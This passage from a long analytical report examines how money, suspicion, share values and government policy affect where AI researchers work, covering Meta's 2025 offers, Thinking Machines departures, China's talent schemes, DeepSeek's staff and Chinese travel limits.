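Women had particular reason to worry, since jokes and memes about seductive Asian spies appeared online almost at once. April Moh, a board member of Stand with Asian Americans, a legal group that fights workplace discrimination, told the Associated Press that someone had jokingly asked one woman whether she was a spy. Women who work in technology told Moh that colleagues questioned them about laptop security when they visited China. Rachel Lee, the group's president, said the case fed an old belief that Asians are permanent foreigners and disloyal. The writer May-lee Chai traced the suspicion of Asian women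 to the Page Act of 1875, which restricted immigration from Asia and barred women coming for prostitution.

People who work against discrimination collected these individual accounts within days of the resignation. Nobody has yet measured whether Asian American engineers are losing jobs or promotions because of the scandal. But the China Initiative suggests that fear can change where scientists work even when very few face charges.

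Some of the language in Congress will have made the fear worse. Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted, and told Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable." He may have meant only that executives should obey export law. But Huang is an American citizen who was born in Taiwan and moved to the United States as a child, so a question about allegiance sounds different put to him than to an executive born in Ohio. Warren's accusation about profit would apply equally to both.

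Most of the security questions have nothing to do with ancestry. If Huang had an undisclosed relationship with an executive of a customer whom prosecutors suspected of smuggling, Nvidia would have had a conflict of interest wherever she came from. The company could require every senior manager to disclose such relationships. Employers could also give the same laptop instructions to everyone who travels to China, whether the traveler is a Chinese American engineer visiting her parents or a white salesman visiting a client.

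## Meta's 2025 offers to AI researchers

Suspicion can drive researchers out of a country, but it is harder to test whether money can attract them, because a new job usually changes a person's colleagues, city and work as well as their salary. The closest thing to an experiment came in 2025, when Meta offered some AI researchers more than most chief executives earn.

Meta badly needed AI researchers after reviewers widely panned Llama 4, the family of models it released in April 2025. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly courted researchers himself at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe.

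Many of the people Zuckerberg approached already did similar work in the same part of California, so the biggest change for them would have been the pay. Meta's reputation was unlikely to attract them. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, cites a researcher who said people didn't trust the company after it laid off about 3,600 employees early that year. A former Meta engineering director told her that huge salaries would not keep people at a company their peers looked down on.

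Meta's offers don't show how much money alone affects recruitment. Meta chose whom to approach, could offer them a lot of computing power as well as money, and never published its terms. An experiment would have offered different sums to similar people at random.

### The reported sums

Deedy Das, a venture capitalist who had spoken to several of the people Zuckerberg was trying to recruit, told Goldman that the offers started at $2 million a year. He later claimed that Zuckerberg was negotiating pay of more than $10 million a year in "cold hard liquid money" for people at the big labs.

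In mid-June Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that $100 million was the total compensation for some new hires, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The same article cites a Wired report that the sum was for the first year of a larger deal. The difference matters because a new hire usually gets a signing bonus soon after arriving, while most of a multi-year package depends on staying and on the share price. Altman had a reason to make the offers sound extravagant, and Bosworth had a reason to play them down, since Meta's other engineers might have wanted the same.

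Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, accepted a package from Meta that Bloomberg valued at $200 million over several years, more than Apple pays anyone except its chief executive.

The largest reported offers were to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded with old colleagues. Wired put the offers at between $200 million and more than $1 billion over several years. Meta replied that the report was wrong "in various ways" and that it had made offers to only a handful of people there, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025).

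The Wall Street Journal then reported that one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, could have earned as much as $1.5 billion over six years if he received full bonuses and his shares paid out in full. A Meta spokesman called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Without an offer letter, outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.5 billion Meta promised.

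### Who accepted and who refused

Many people accepted Meta's offers. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on one Friday in June: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Jack Rae joined from Google DeepMind, and Daniel Gross joined from Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he had co-founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) count at least 14 researchers whom Meta had reportedly hired by the end of June, in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

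Das knew of several researchers who turned Zuckerberg down and took jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that everyone at Thinking Machines who received an offer that summer declined it. Murati had also turned down Meta's offer to buy the company, reportedly for about $1 billion.

The Thinking Machines refusals became the best-known evidence that AI researchers care about more than money. Jacobs, in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*, attributed them to loyalty, a shared mission and doubts about using important technology to serve advertisers. He wrote that Zuckerberg had approached dozens of the start-up's employees, while Meta said it had made a handful of offers. Both could be true if most of the conversations never led to an offer. But five refusals would be less surprising than fifty, especially if the five were founders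 with large shareholdings.

Meta also lost some of the researchers it had attracted with money. Ethan Knight left its core research team within weeks of joining, and two other recruits, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, left the wider division at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI but stayed, and Meta made him chief scientist of its new laboratory.

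### What happened to Thinking Machines

Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, only a few months after refusing its offer, for an undisclosed sum. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Joshua Gross, who had built Thinking Machines Lab's main product, moved to Meta in March, and another founding member joined Elon Musk's xAI. By April, Meta had hired five members of the founding team, OpenAI three and xAI one, according to TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

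Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, cite a former OpenAI researcher in touch with employees at the start-up, Thinking Machines. The researcher said that money was the main reason for the January departures and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This is one anonymous person's view, and Kahn and Goldman suggest other reasons. Thinking Machines may have struggled to get enough chips, and unclear product plans had frustrated some employees, although the same researcher thought the company had recently dealt with that.

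Zoph is a poor example of someone leaving for money. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications told her own staff that Zoph had already said he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. He left OpenAI again in June.

The founders' shares help explain both the refusals and the later departures. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion in July 2025, and by November it was discussing a new funding round at $50 billion. The founders' stakes are not public, but a founder with 3%, for example, would have held $360 million on paper at the first valuation and $1.5 billion at the second. Such a founder could have refused several hundred million dollars from Meta and still expected to come out ahead. But in April 2026 the company was still valued at $12 billion. As the chance of a higher valuation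 faded, Meta's publicly traded shares would have looked more attractive.

Some refusals may also have been part of the bargaining. A person who turns down an offer in July and accepts one in October may have changed their mind about the mission or received a better offer. Articles from August 2025 can't show which, because the negotiations had not finished.

Tulloch did not stay at Meta for long either. Albergotti reported on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving, citing one person briefed on the matter (*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). He had apparently waited to leave until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, on 8 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, but neither company confirmed it at the time. His reasons are unknown.

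His exit shows that a researcher may collect only a small part of a reported package. If Meta had really agreed to pay him $1.5 billion in equal instalments over six years, he would have earned about $230 million in his 11 months and given up the other $1.27 billion. If he came back for the money, he cared about it, but he still left most of it behind if the package was anywhere near that large. Anthropic may have made up some of the loss, as TNW had reported in August that the company paid the highest salaries in the industry.

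### What the new team built

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model as competitive but not dominant. It scored 89.5% on a test of difficult science questions, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (92.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (92.7%). It came first on a hard set of health questions, with 42.8%. These results were published by Meta, which a year earlier had used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to raise that model's scores.

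Kan and colleagues were less impressed, and found that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models of about the same age, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. In July they tried its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, and judged that as an agent it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. By then Anthropic had released stronger models than Opus 4.6. Kan and colleagues did not plan to move any of their own work to Muse Spark 1.1.

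Meta has since released several more models. In *Muse Wonder* (12 October 2026), Meta calls the Muse Wonder series its most capable yet and claims leading results on tests of agents, memory and coding, again based on its own evaluations. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (9 November 2026) presents Muse Ember, a small model that Meta says matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which strengthens the claim, but Meta estimated the cost of running its own model.

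Within about a year, Meta went from a failed model to a respectable one, and a few months later it had models that might be competitive with the best. The recruits probably deserve much of the credit, but Meta also committed vast resources elsewhere. It planned to invest $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, mostly in AI data centres, and assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks. Nobody knows how well the recruits would have done without those resources, or how well Meta's old team would have done with them.

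The campaign also led some of Meta's existing researchers to leave. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after it asked him to report to Wang, who was 28. He told the Financial Times, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." He raised $1 billion for a new laboratory in Paris and recruited almost all of its founding team from Meta.

### Counting arrivals and departures

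Famous researchers are a poor sample, since newspapers rarely report that an ordinary research engineer has changed jobs. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives Zeki's arrivals-to-departures ratios (the number of people hired for each one who leaves) for four of the ten.

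| Laboratory | Hired for each person who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

Meta made the largest offers of 2025 but had a lower ratio that year than OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that very high pay for a few people did not make the company as a whole especially attractive. But Meta also cut about 600 jobs in its research and AI infrastructure units that October. If Zeki counted those people as departures, the ratio is low partly because of layoffs, not because employees chose to leave.

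The ratio also makes fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff than they are. A laboratory of 100 people that hired 110 in a year and lost five would have a ratio of 22. A laboratory of 1,000 people that hired 100 and lost 50 would have a ratio of 2, although both would have lost 5% of the staff they started with.

By Zeki's count, Anthropic has grown about 152% a year and OpenAI about 97%. If they grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic would have lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21), and OpenAI about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). Anthropic still does much better, but by a factor of three instead of four.

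TNW cites figures that put researcher retention at 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI, so DeepMind does better on this measure even though its ratio is now much worse. The retention figures and the ratios may cover different periods and jobs. DeepMind also enforces agreements that stop some departing staff from working for a competitor for six to twelve months while it pays their full salary, which may discourage people from resigning.

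Public profiles have other weaknesses. Some people never post one, and others update theirs late. The day after Albergotti's report, Tulloch's website still listed him at Meta. Profiles also don't show what somebody earned, what they turned down or why they moved. Zeki left out managers and executives, who include some of the most expensive recruits.

According to Zeki, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft were attracting people with cash, while Anthropic and OpenAI offered shares that might soar when the companies went public. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Meta therefore did recruit a fair number of people with money, though slightly more chose Anthropic.

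### Noam Shazeer

Google had used the same method a year before Meta. In August 2024 it paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Shazeer helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Google made him one of the leaders of its Gemini models.

In June 2026, less than two years after the deal, Shazeer left for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic.

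Google's $2 billion covered part of Shazeer's team as well as Shazeer himself. But even his share must have made him very rich, which may have made him harder to keep. Someone with $500 million gains much less from another $50 million than someone with $1 million does. Das made the same point to Goldman about some of the people Zuckerberg approached, who "have too much money already and can't be bought".

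OpenAI could still offer Shazeer shares in a company that had not yet gone public, which Google couldn't. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could rise much further after a stock market debut than those of companies already public. It also lists access to computing power, a company's chance of leading the field and trust in its leaders among the things top researchers weigh. Any of these could explain Shazeer's move.

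### The freedom to publish

DeepMind's staff also lost some freedom. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened internal review of its papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Researchers found it harder to publish results that would help competitors or reveal weaknesses in Google's products. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

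A study by the economist Scott Stern suggests that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Simply comparing salaries in jobs that allow publishing with salaries in jobs that forbid it hides any such trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and freedom.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoided this by comparing different offers to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, and found 66 who had received 166 offers between them. Across the whole group, jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as jobs that didn't. Among offers to the same scientist, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less.

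The evidence for that number is weak. Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, and more than 90% of all the offers allowed publishing, so only about a dozen could have forbidden it. When he excluded academic jobs, the difference shrank and became only marginally significant.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how they would trade pay against publishing. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to work in industry would give it up without extra pay. People who thought highly of their own ability, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also expected higher pay in jobs that let them publish, so a laboratory can't hire the best people cheaply just by letting them publish.

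Neither study involved offers nearly as large as Meta's. The salaries in Stern's survey averaged a little over $60,000, so a quarter of that was about $15,000 a year. An AI researcher who valued publishing ten times as much would still choose an extra $10 million a year. The freedom to publish probably matters most when competing offers are close, or when a researcher is already so rich that more money makes little difference.

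It also can't explain most of DeepMind's losses. Of the people who left, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which reveal little about how they train their best models. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had more reason to go to a university. DeepMind's new rules may have helped persuade people to leave, but they don't explain why so many chose Anthropic.

### The price of a refusal

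The value of Anthropic's shares may explain more. For example, a Meta package could look irresistible in the summer of 2025 to an Anthropic researcher who had $10 million in shares at the March 2025 valuation, and still turn out to be worth less than staying if the shares rose enough.

- Value of Anthropic in March 2025: $61.5 billion.
- Value after its first day on the stock market in November 2026: about $1.75 trillion.
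- Increase: 1,750 ÷ 61.5 = about 28.5 times.
- Value of the researcher's shares before dilution: $10 million × 28.5 = about $285 million.

Dilution lowers this, because existing holders own a smaller percentage of a company each time it sells new shares. Anthropic sold about 7% of itself in September 2025, 8% in February 2026 and 7% in May, so the researcher would have kept about 80% of the original percentage (0.93 × 0.92 × 0.93), and the shares would be worth around $227 million. Selling shares to the public and issuing new ones to employees would reduce that further, and the researcher would also owe tax.

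This is still more than twice the $100 million that Altman and Bosworth argued about. Anyone who held about $4.4 million of Anthropic shares in March 2025 and kept them would have ended up with roughly $100 million before tax.

However, the comparison applies only to shares the researcher would have lost by leaving. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, called vesting, and people who resign normally keep what has already vested. If half of the $10 million had vested, the researcher could have kept that half and taken Meta's $100 million. By staying, they would have gained only the other half, worth about $114 million in November 2026.

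The researcher also couldn't have known what would happen. In March 2025 investors were willing to buy or sell those shares for $10 million, so they thought an increase of this size was very unlikely. Even if all the shares were unvested and would have become worthless unless they reached $227 million, a person who cared only about the average payoff would have needed about a 44% chance of reaching it (100 ÷ 227) to refuse $100 million. Most people dislike risk and would have wanted better odds. By September 2025 the same shares were worth about $28 million, which made Anthropic look more promising but was still $72 million less than the offer.

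A researcher with $10 million in unvested shares who turned down a firm offer of $100 million was either much more optimistic than investors or wanted something besides money. An early employee with $50 million in unvested shares could have refused for purely financial reasons, because by September those shares were worth almost $140 million. Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, because almost nothing is public about each person's unvested shares or the exact terms of Meta's offer.

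A few people seem to have acted against their financial interests. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in September 2025 partly over its language about China, and any unvested shares he gave up would since have multiplied in value. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its stock market debut, warning that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Both had moral objections that more money might not have overcome. By contrast, a researcher who chooses OpenAI over Meta can follow their interests and still become extremely rich.

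Most of the refusals in 2025 are better evidence that the researchers had good alternatives than that they were indifferent to money. Those who refused generally stayed at or joined companies whose shares might rise enormously, and the group best known for refusing began to break up within months. Colleagues, computing power and belief in the work probably mattered too, partly because they affect what a company's shares will be worth. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has the best people and the best chance of leading the field has both a scientific and a financial reason to work there.

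This makes recruitment harder for a government that has plenty of cash but no leading AI company. It would have to pay researchers as much as they hope the shares they give up will be worth. Even if it recruited them, it could lose them within a year, as Meta apparently lost Tulloch.

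## China's talent programmes and the researchers who stay or return

Since the 1990s, the Chinese government has paid some scientists to return from the United States or Europe, often after a decade there. By contrast, most of the researchers Meta approached could have taken the job without moving. Chinese universities have also trained many more researchers who never left the country. In 2026, the government began restricting foreign travel by some of China's leading AI specialists.

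### What the Thousand Talents schemes offered

The Thousand Talents Plan of 2008 aimed to bring back 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010 for academics under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral research. It recruited 3,535 people.

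Each young recruit got 500,000 yuan tax-free, then worth about $80,000, and a grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*. Universities and local governments could add to this, often with housing or a housing subsidy. Beijing's city government announced its own project for overseas recruits in 2009, according to *The Evolution of China’s Foreign Talent Policy*.

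The senior scheme often let recruits keep their American jobs while working in China. Undisclosed jobs of this kind led to several China Initiative cases. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) explains that the youth branch required a full-time move. The youth branch is therefore a better test of whether money can persuade a scientist to change countries.

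### Who accepted and who declined

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published the best-known evaluation of the youth branch in the journal Science in January 2023. They started with the 721 people who won awards between 2011 and 2013, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. Of these, 339 had doctorates from abroad, accepted the offer and spent at least five years doing research in China. Another 73 turned the offer down. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* gives these figures for the period before the recruits returned:

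| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Publications a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Productivity among young US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The scientists who accepted were very good, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 programmes in their fields, but most were working in somebody else's laboratory. They differed from those who declined much more in their jobs and grants than in how much they published.

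Even the smallest start-up grant, about $160,000, equalled about 36 years of research funding for the average scientist who accepted, but only about five years for the average scientist who declined. Shi and colleagues concluded that the scheme appealed to young scientists with the ability "but not the funding to run their own labs". They thought the best stayed in the United States because they could already do independent research there and probably preferred the social and cultural environment.

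The 73 refusals may understate how hard it was to attract the best scientists. One who was completely happy at Stanford would probably never have applied, and so would not appear in the figures. Some of those who applied may have wanted an offer to show their own university.

The Young Thousand Talents programme was open to every nationality, but few non-Chinese people took part, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* (2023). The same money was evidently more attractive to people who already had family in China and spoke the language.

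### What the recruits did with the money

Shi and colleagues tested whether returning helped the recruits' work by matching each of them with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but stayed at a university abroad. The recruits went on to publish 27% more papers than their matches, and the advantage held in high-impact journals. They also published 144% more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory.

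Adjusting for funding and team size reduced the recruits' lead in last-author papers from 144% to about 40%, so these two factors seem to account for roughly 70% of the gap. The recruits did especially well in chemistry and the life sciences, where scientists need expensive equipment and large teams.

These results may overstate the programme's success. The study covers only recruits who stayed in China for at least five years, so it leaves out anyone who returned, struggled and left early. The last-author figure also partly measures rank, because a professor with ten students will be listed last on many papers regardless of the papers' quality. Every recruit received both a personal payment and a laboratory grant, so the study can't show which one led people to move.

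Still, the programme looks cheap. It used less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget, Physics World reports, and gave able people the means to do more work than they otherwise would have. An AI researcher in the same position would want computing power more than laboratory benches, so American export controls on chips may also make it harder for Chinese employers to recruit.

The scheme may have had less difficulty attracting the very best scientists since 2013. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who tracked authors in highly selective science journals. They counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The most-cited Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return over the period, compared with less-cited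 colleagues.

The rise in returns is probably real but smaller than it looks. The records begin in 2003, so a scientist who returned in 2004 was counted only if they had published in one of these journals while abroad in 2003. Chemistry accounts for nearly all of the shift towards stronger scientists, and the study also covers physics and the life sciences but not computer science, so it is weak evidence about AI.

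Returning scientists might help people who never went abroad. Local scientists' citation scores rose by about 8% in the year they first worked with a returnee, and by about 15% three years later. If something similar happens in AI, an experienced engineer from Google could contribute much more to a Chinese laboratory than their own work.

### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

DeepSeek became the best-known example of a Chinese laboratory that relied on people trained at home. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, to trace the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers or universities could be found, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

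The two researchers repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in June 2026. By then DeepSeek had published seven such papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers were known, 145 (53.5%) had never held a post or studied outside China. Only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China.

The details behind these totals are less reliable than they appear. Many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so OpenAlex can merge two people into one. It links DeepSeek's staff to American institutions including Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, although all four wrote papers for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Zegart and Johnston also list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the people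 who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but his publicly known career has been entirely in China.

Errors like these would mostly add foreign jobs that never existed, so the true share of DeepSeek's staff with purely Chinese careers could well be higher than 53.5%. But OpenAlex can also miss time abroad that produced no publications, such as a master's degree in London, which would make the true share lower. Merged profiles would also combine two people's citations, which casts some doubt on the Hoover Institution's finding that the 80 authors with American experience are the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations.

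Not all the authors credited in DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model were researchers. The paper lists 148 people in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. It presents this as evidence that America fails to keep the people it trains. But everyone in the sample wrote papers for a Chinese company. A Chinese engineer who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google would almost never be in it, so the figure can't show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States.

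Zegart and Johnston describe the usual path of study abroad and return as a "state-aligned mobility model". Their data show where people worked, but not whether the government sent them or called them back. A graduate who came home to be near elderly parents would look the same in their OpenAlex data as one the government had recruited.

DeepSeek was founded in 2023, when most of its future staff already lived in China, so it mainly had to compete on pay with Alibaba and ByteDance rather than Meta. China had paid for the staff's education years earlier, without knowing which of them would be good at building language models.

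Beijing continues to spend money this way. Since 2024, the country's main fund for basic research has let the best young scientists in one programme renew a five-year grant of 4 million yuan, first for 8 million and then for 16 million, according to the South China Morning Post. The top tenth could receive 28 million yuan over 15 years, or about $4 million. They have to spend it on research, and it is around 2% of the $200 million package Meta reportedly gave Ruoming Pang. But training researchers takes time, and a student who starts a first degree this year may not finish a doctorate until the mid-2030s.

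### How many stay in the United States

A better way to measure departures is to start with researchers in the United States and see where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They used an earlier sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in AI. Exactly 100 of them had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions that year.

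By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The sample is small, so the true share who moved to China could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Even so, most of these researchers stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and years of uncertainty over visas. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called America's success in keeping them "honestly quite surprising".

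The 100 were already established in the United States by 2019, and many have since become professors there. Their careers can't show what a student who finishes a doctorate in 2026 will do, or how many students now decide not to come. The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker, the earlier study from which the sample was drawn, provides some evidence on this because the institute repeated it with authors from 2022. Most of the results come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the 38% in the last row comes from KrASIA.

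| Top AI researchers at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Had a Chinese first degree, among those at American institutions | 27% | 38% |

These figures look like a large American loss, but a little multiplication gives a different picture.

- Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019: 27% of 59% = about 16% of the whole group.
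- The same in 2022: 38% of 42% = about 16%.

Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States remained the same share of the world's top researchers, and their number probably rose because the conference had grown. China gained because many more people who stayed or returned were doing excellent work. American laboratories also came to depend more on Chinese-educated staff, because the share of top researchers from everywhere else who worked in America fell.

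These figures all come from one conference, where companies like OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their best work. The latest are from 2022, before Chinese laboratories had come close to American ones. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, a researcher had few chances to work at the frontier in China. Now there are several good places there to do it, in the researcher's own language.

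### Those who went back

A count also gives every researcher equal weight. America kept 87% of the group, but the ten who moved to China included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot has since built some of the world's best open-weight models.

More senior people followed. AI Domain News' *The Great AI Return* (2026) lists Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who joined ByteDance in 2025, and Zhou Hao, who led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and joined Alibaba in January 2026. It also lists the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist. In other sciences, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent people left American posts for China in 2026, including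 Chen Ye, a semiconductor specialist who became a professor at Zhejiang University.

These reports cover the new jobs in detail but explain little about why people took them. Yao's wish to build a long-term AGI organisation in China is the closest thing to a stated reason, and it concerns the work more than the pay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe people's reasons for returning as varied and often personal. Fear of American suspicion may have mattered to some of these researchers, but the public record doesn't show that it drove any of the moves.

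Headhunters in Beijing are approaching Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, promising Silicon Valley pay without the difficulties of living there, according to Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* mentions a Chinese robotics start-up that advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. The start-up may never pay that much, and headhunters have an incentive to make returning sound popular. But these salaries are far higher than what the Thousand Talents schemes offered. Wu, Zhou and Yao all joined private companies, which can now make their own offers without a government programme.

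### Limits on leaving

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was requiring leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. Semafor compares this to existing rules for academics and nuclear scientists.

That September, officials extended the approval requirement to the families of some executives in AI and semiconductors. Their spouses and children now need permission even for a short trip, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese article relaying another Bloomberg report. The article adds that this is not a complete ban, and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose travel is restricted. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who said Beijing planned to add more people over time.

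A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the government stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the authorities could define such offences vaguely (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). One Beijing resident said he panicked only when his social media filled with warnings about the date (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026)).

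The regulation at least requires some suspected wrongdoing, whereas the approval system that Bloomberg described applies to people because of what they know. It is particularly effective when it covers families, because an engineer at a conference in Vancouver is less likely to stay there if her husband and son are in Hangzhou.

This supports part of the security argument for caution about Chinese citizens, since it shows that their government is willing to use its power over them and their relatives. But it also counts against the stereotype that Chinese engineers are naturally loyal to Beijing, because a government sure of their loyalty would have less reason to control their holidays.

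Beijing may worry as much about researchers revealing secrets abroad as about them taking jobs there, so its travel limits don't prove that Chinese companies pay too little. It may also fear losing whole companies. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the September report, says official concern grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal.

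The limits also don't stop an Alibaba engineer from joining ByteDance, so Chinese companies still have to compete on pay. Semafor reports that ByteDance has given its AI staff special stock options to keep them from leaving.

Travel restrictions may deter some of the researchers China wants to attract. Suppose that without restrictions, 40 leading researchers would leave China each year and 60 would return. If restrictions stopped 30 from leaving but deterred more than 30 from returning, China would have fewer researchers than it would without them. No published figures show which effect is larger. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious young researchers might now leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them. A researcher at Google in California who is considering an offer from Tencent also has to consider whether she could ever come back, and may want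 much more money if she couldn't.

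## Gulf universities and laboratories

China's recruiters mostly approach people who grew up in China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have far fewer citizens at leading AI laboratories, so they have to persuade foreigners to settle in a country where most have no family.

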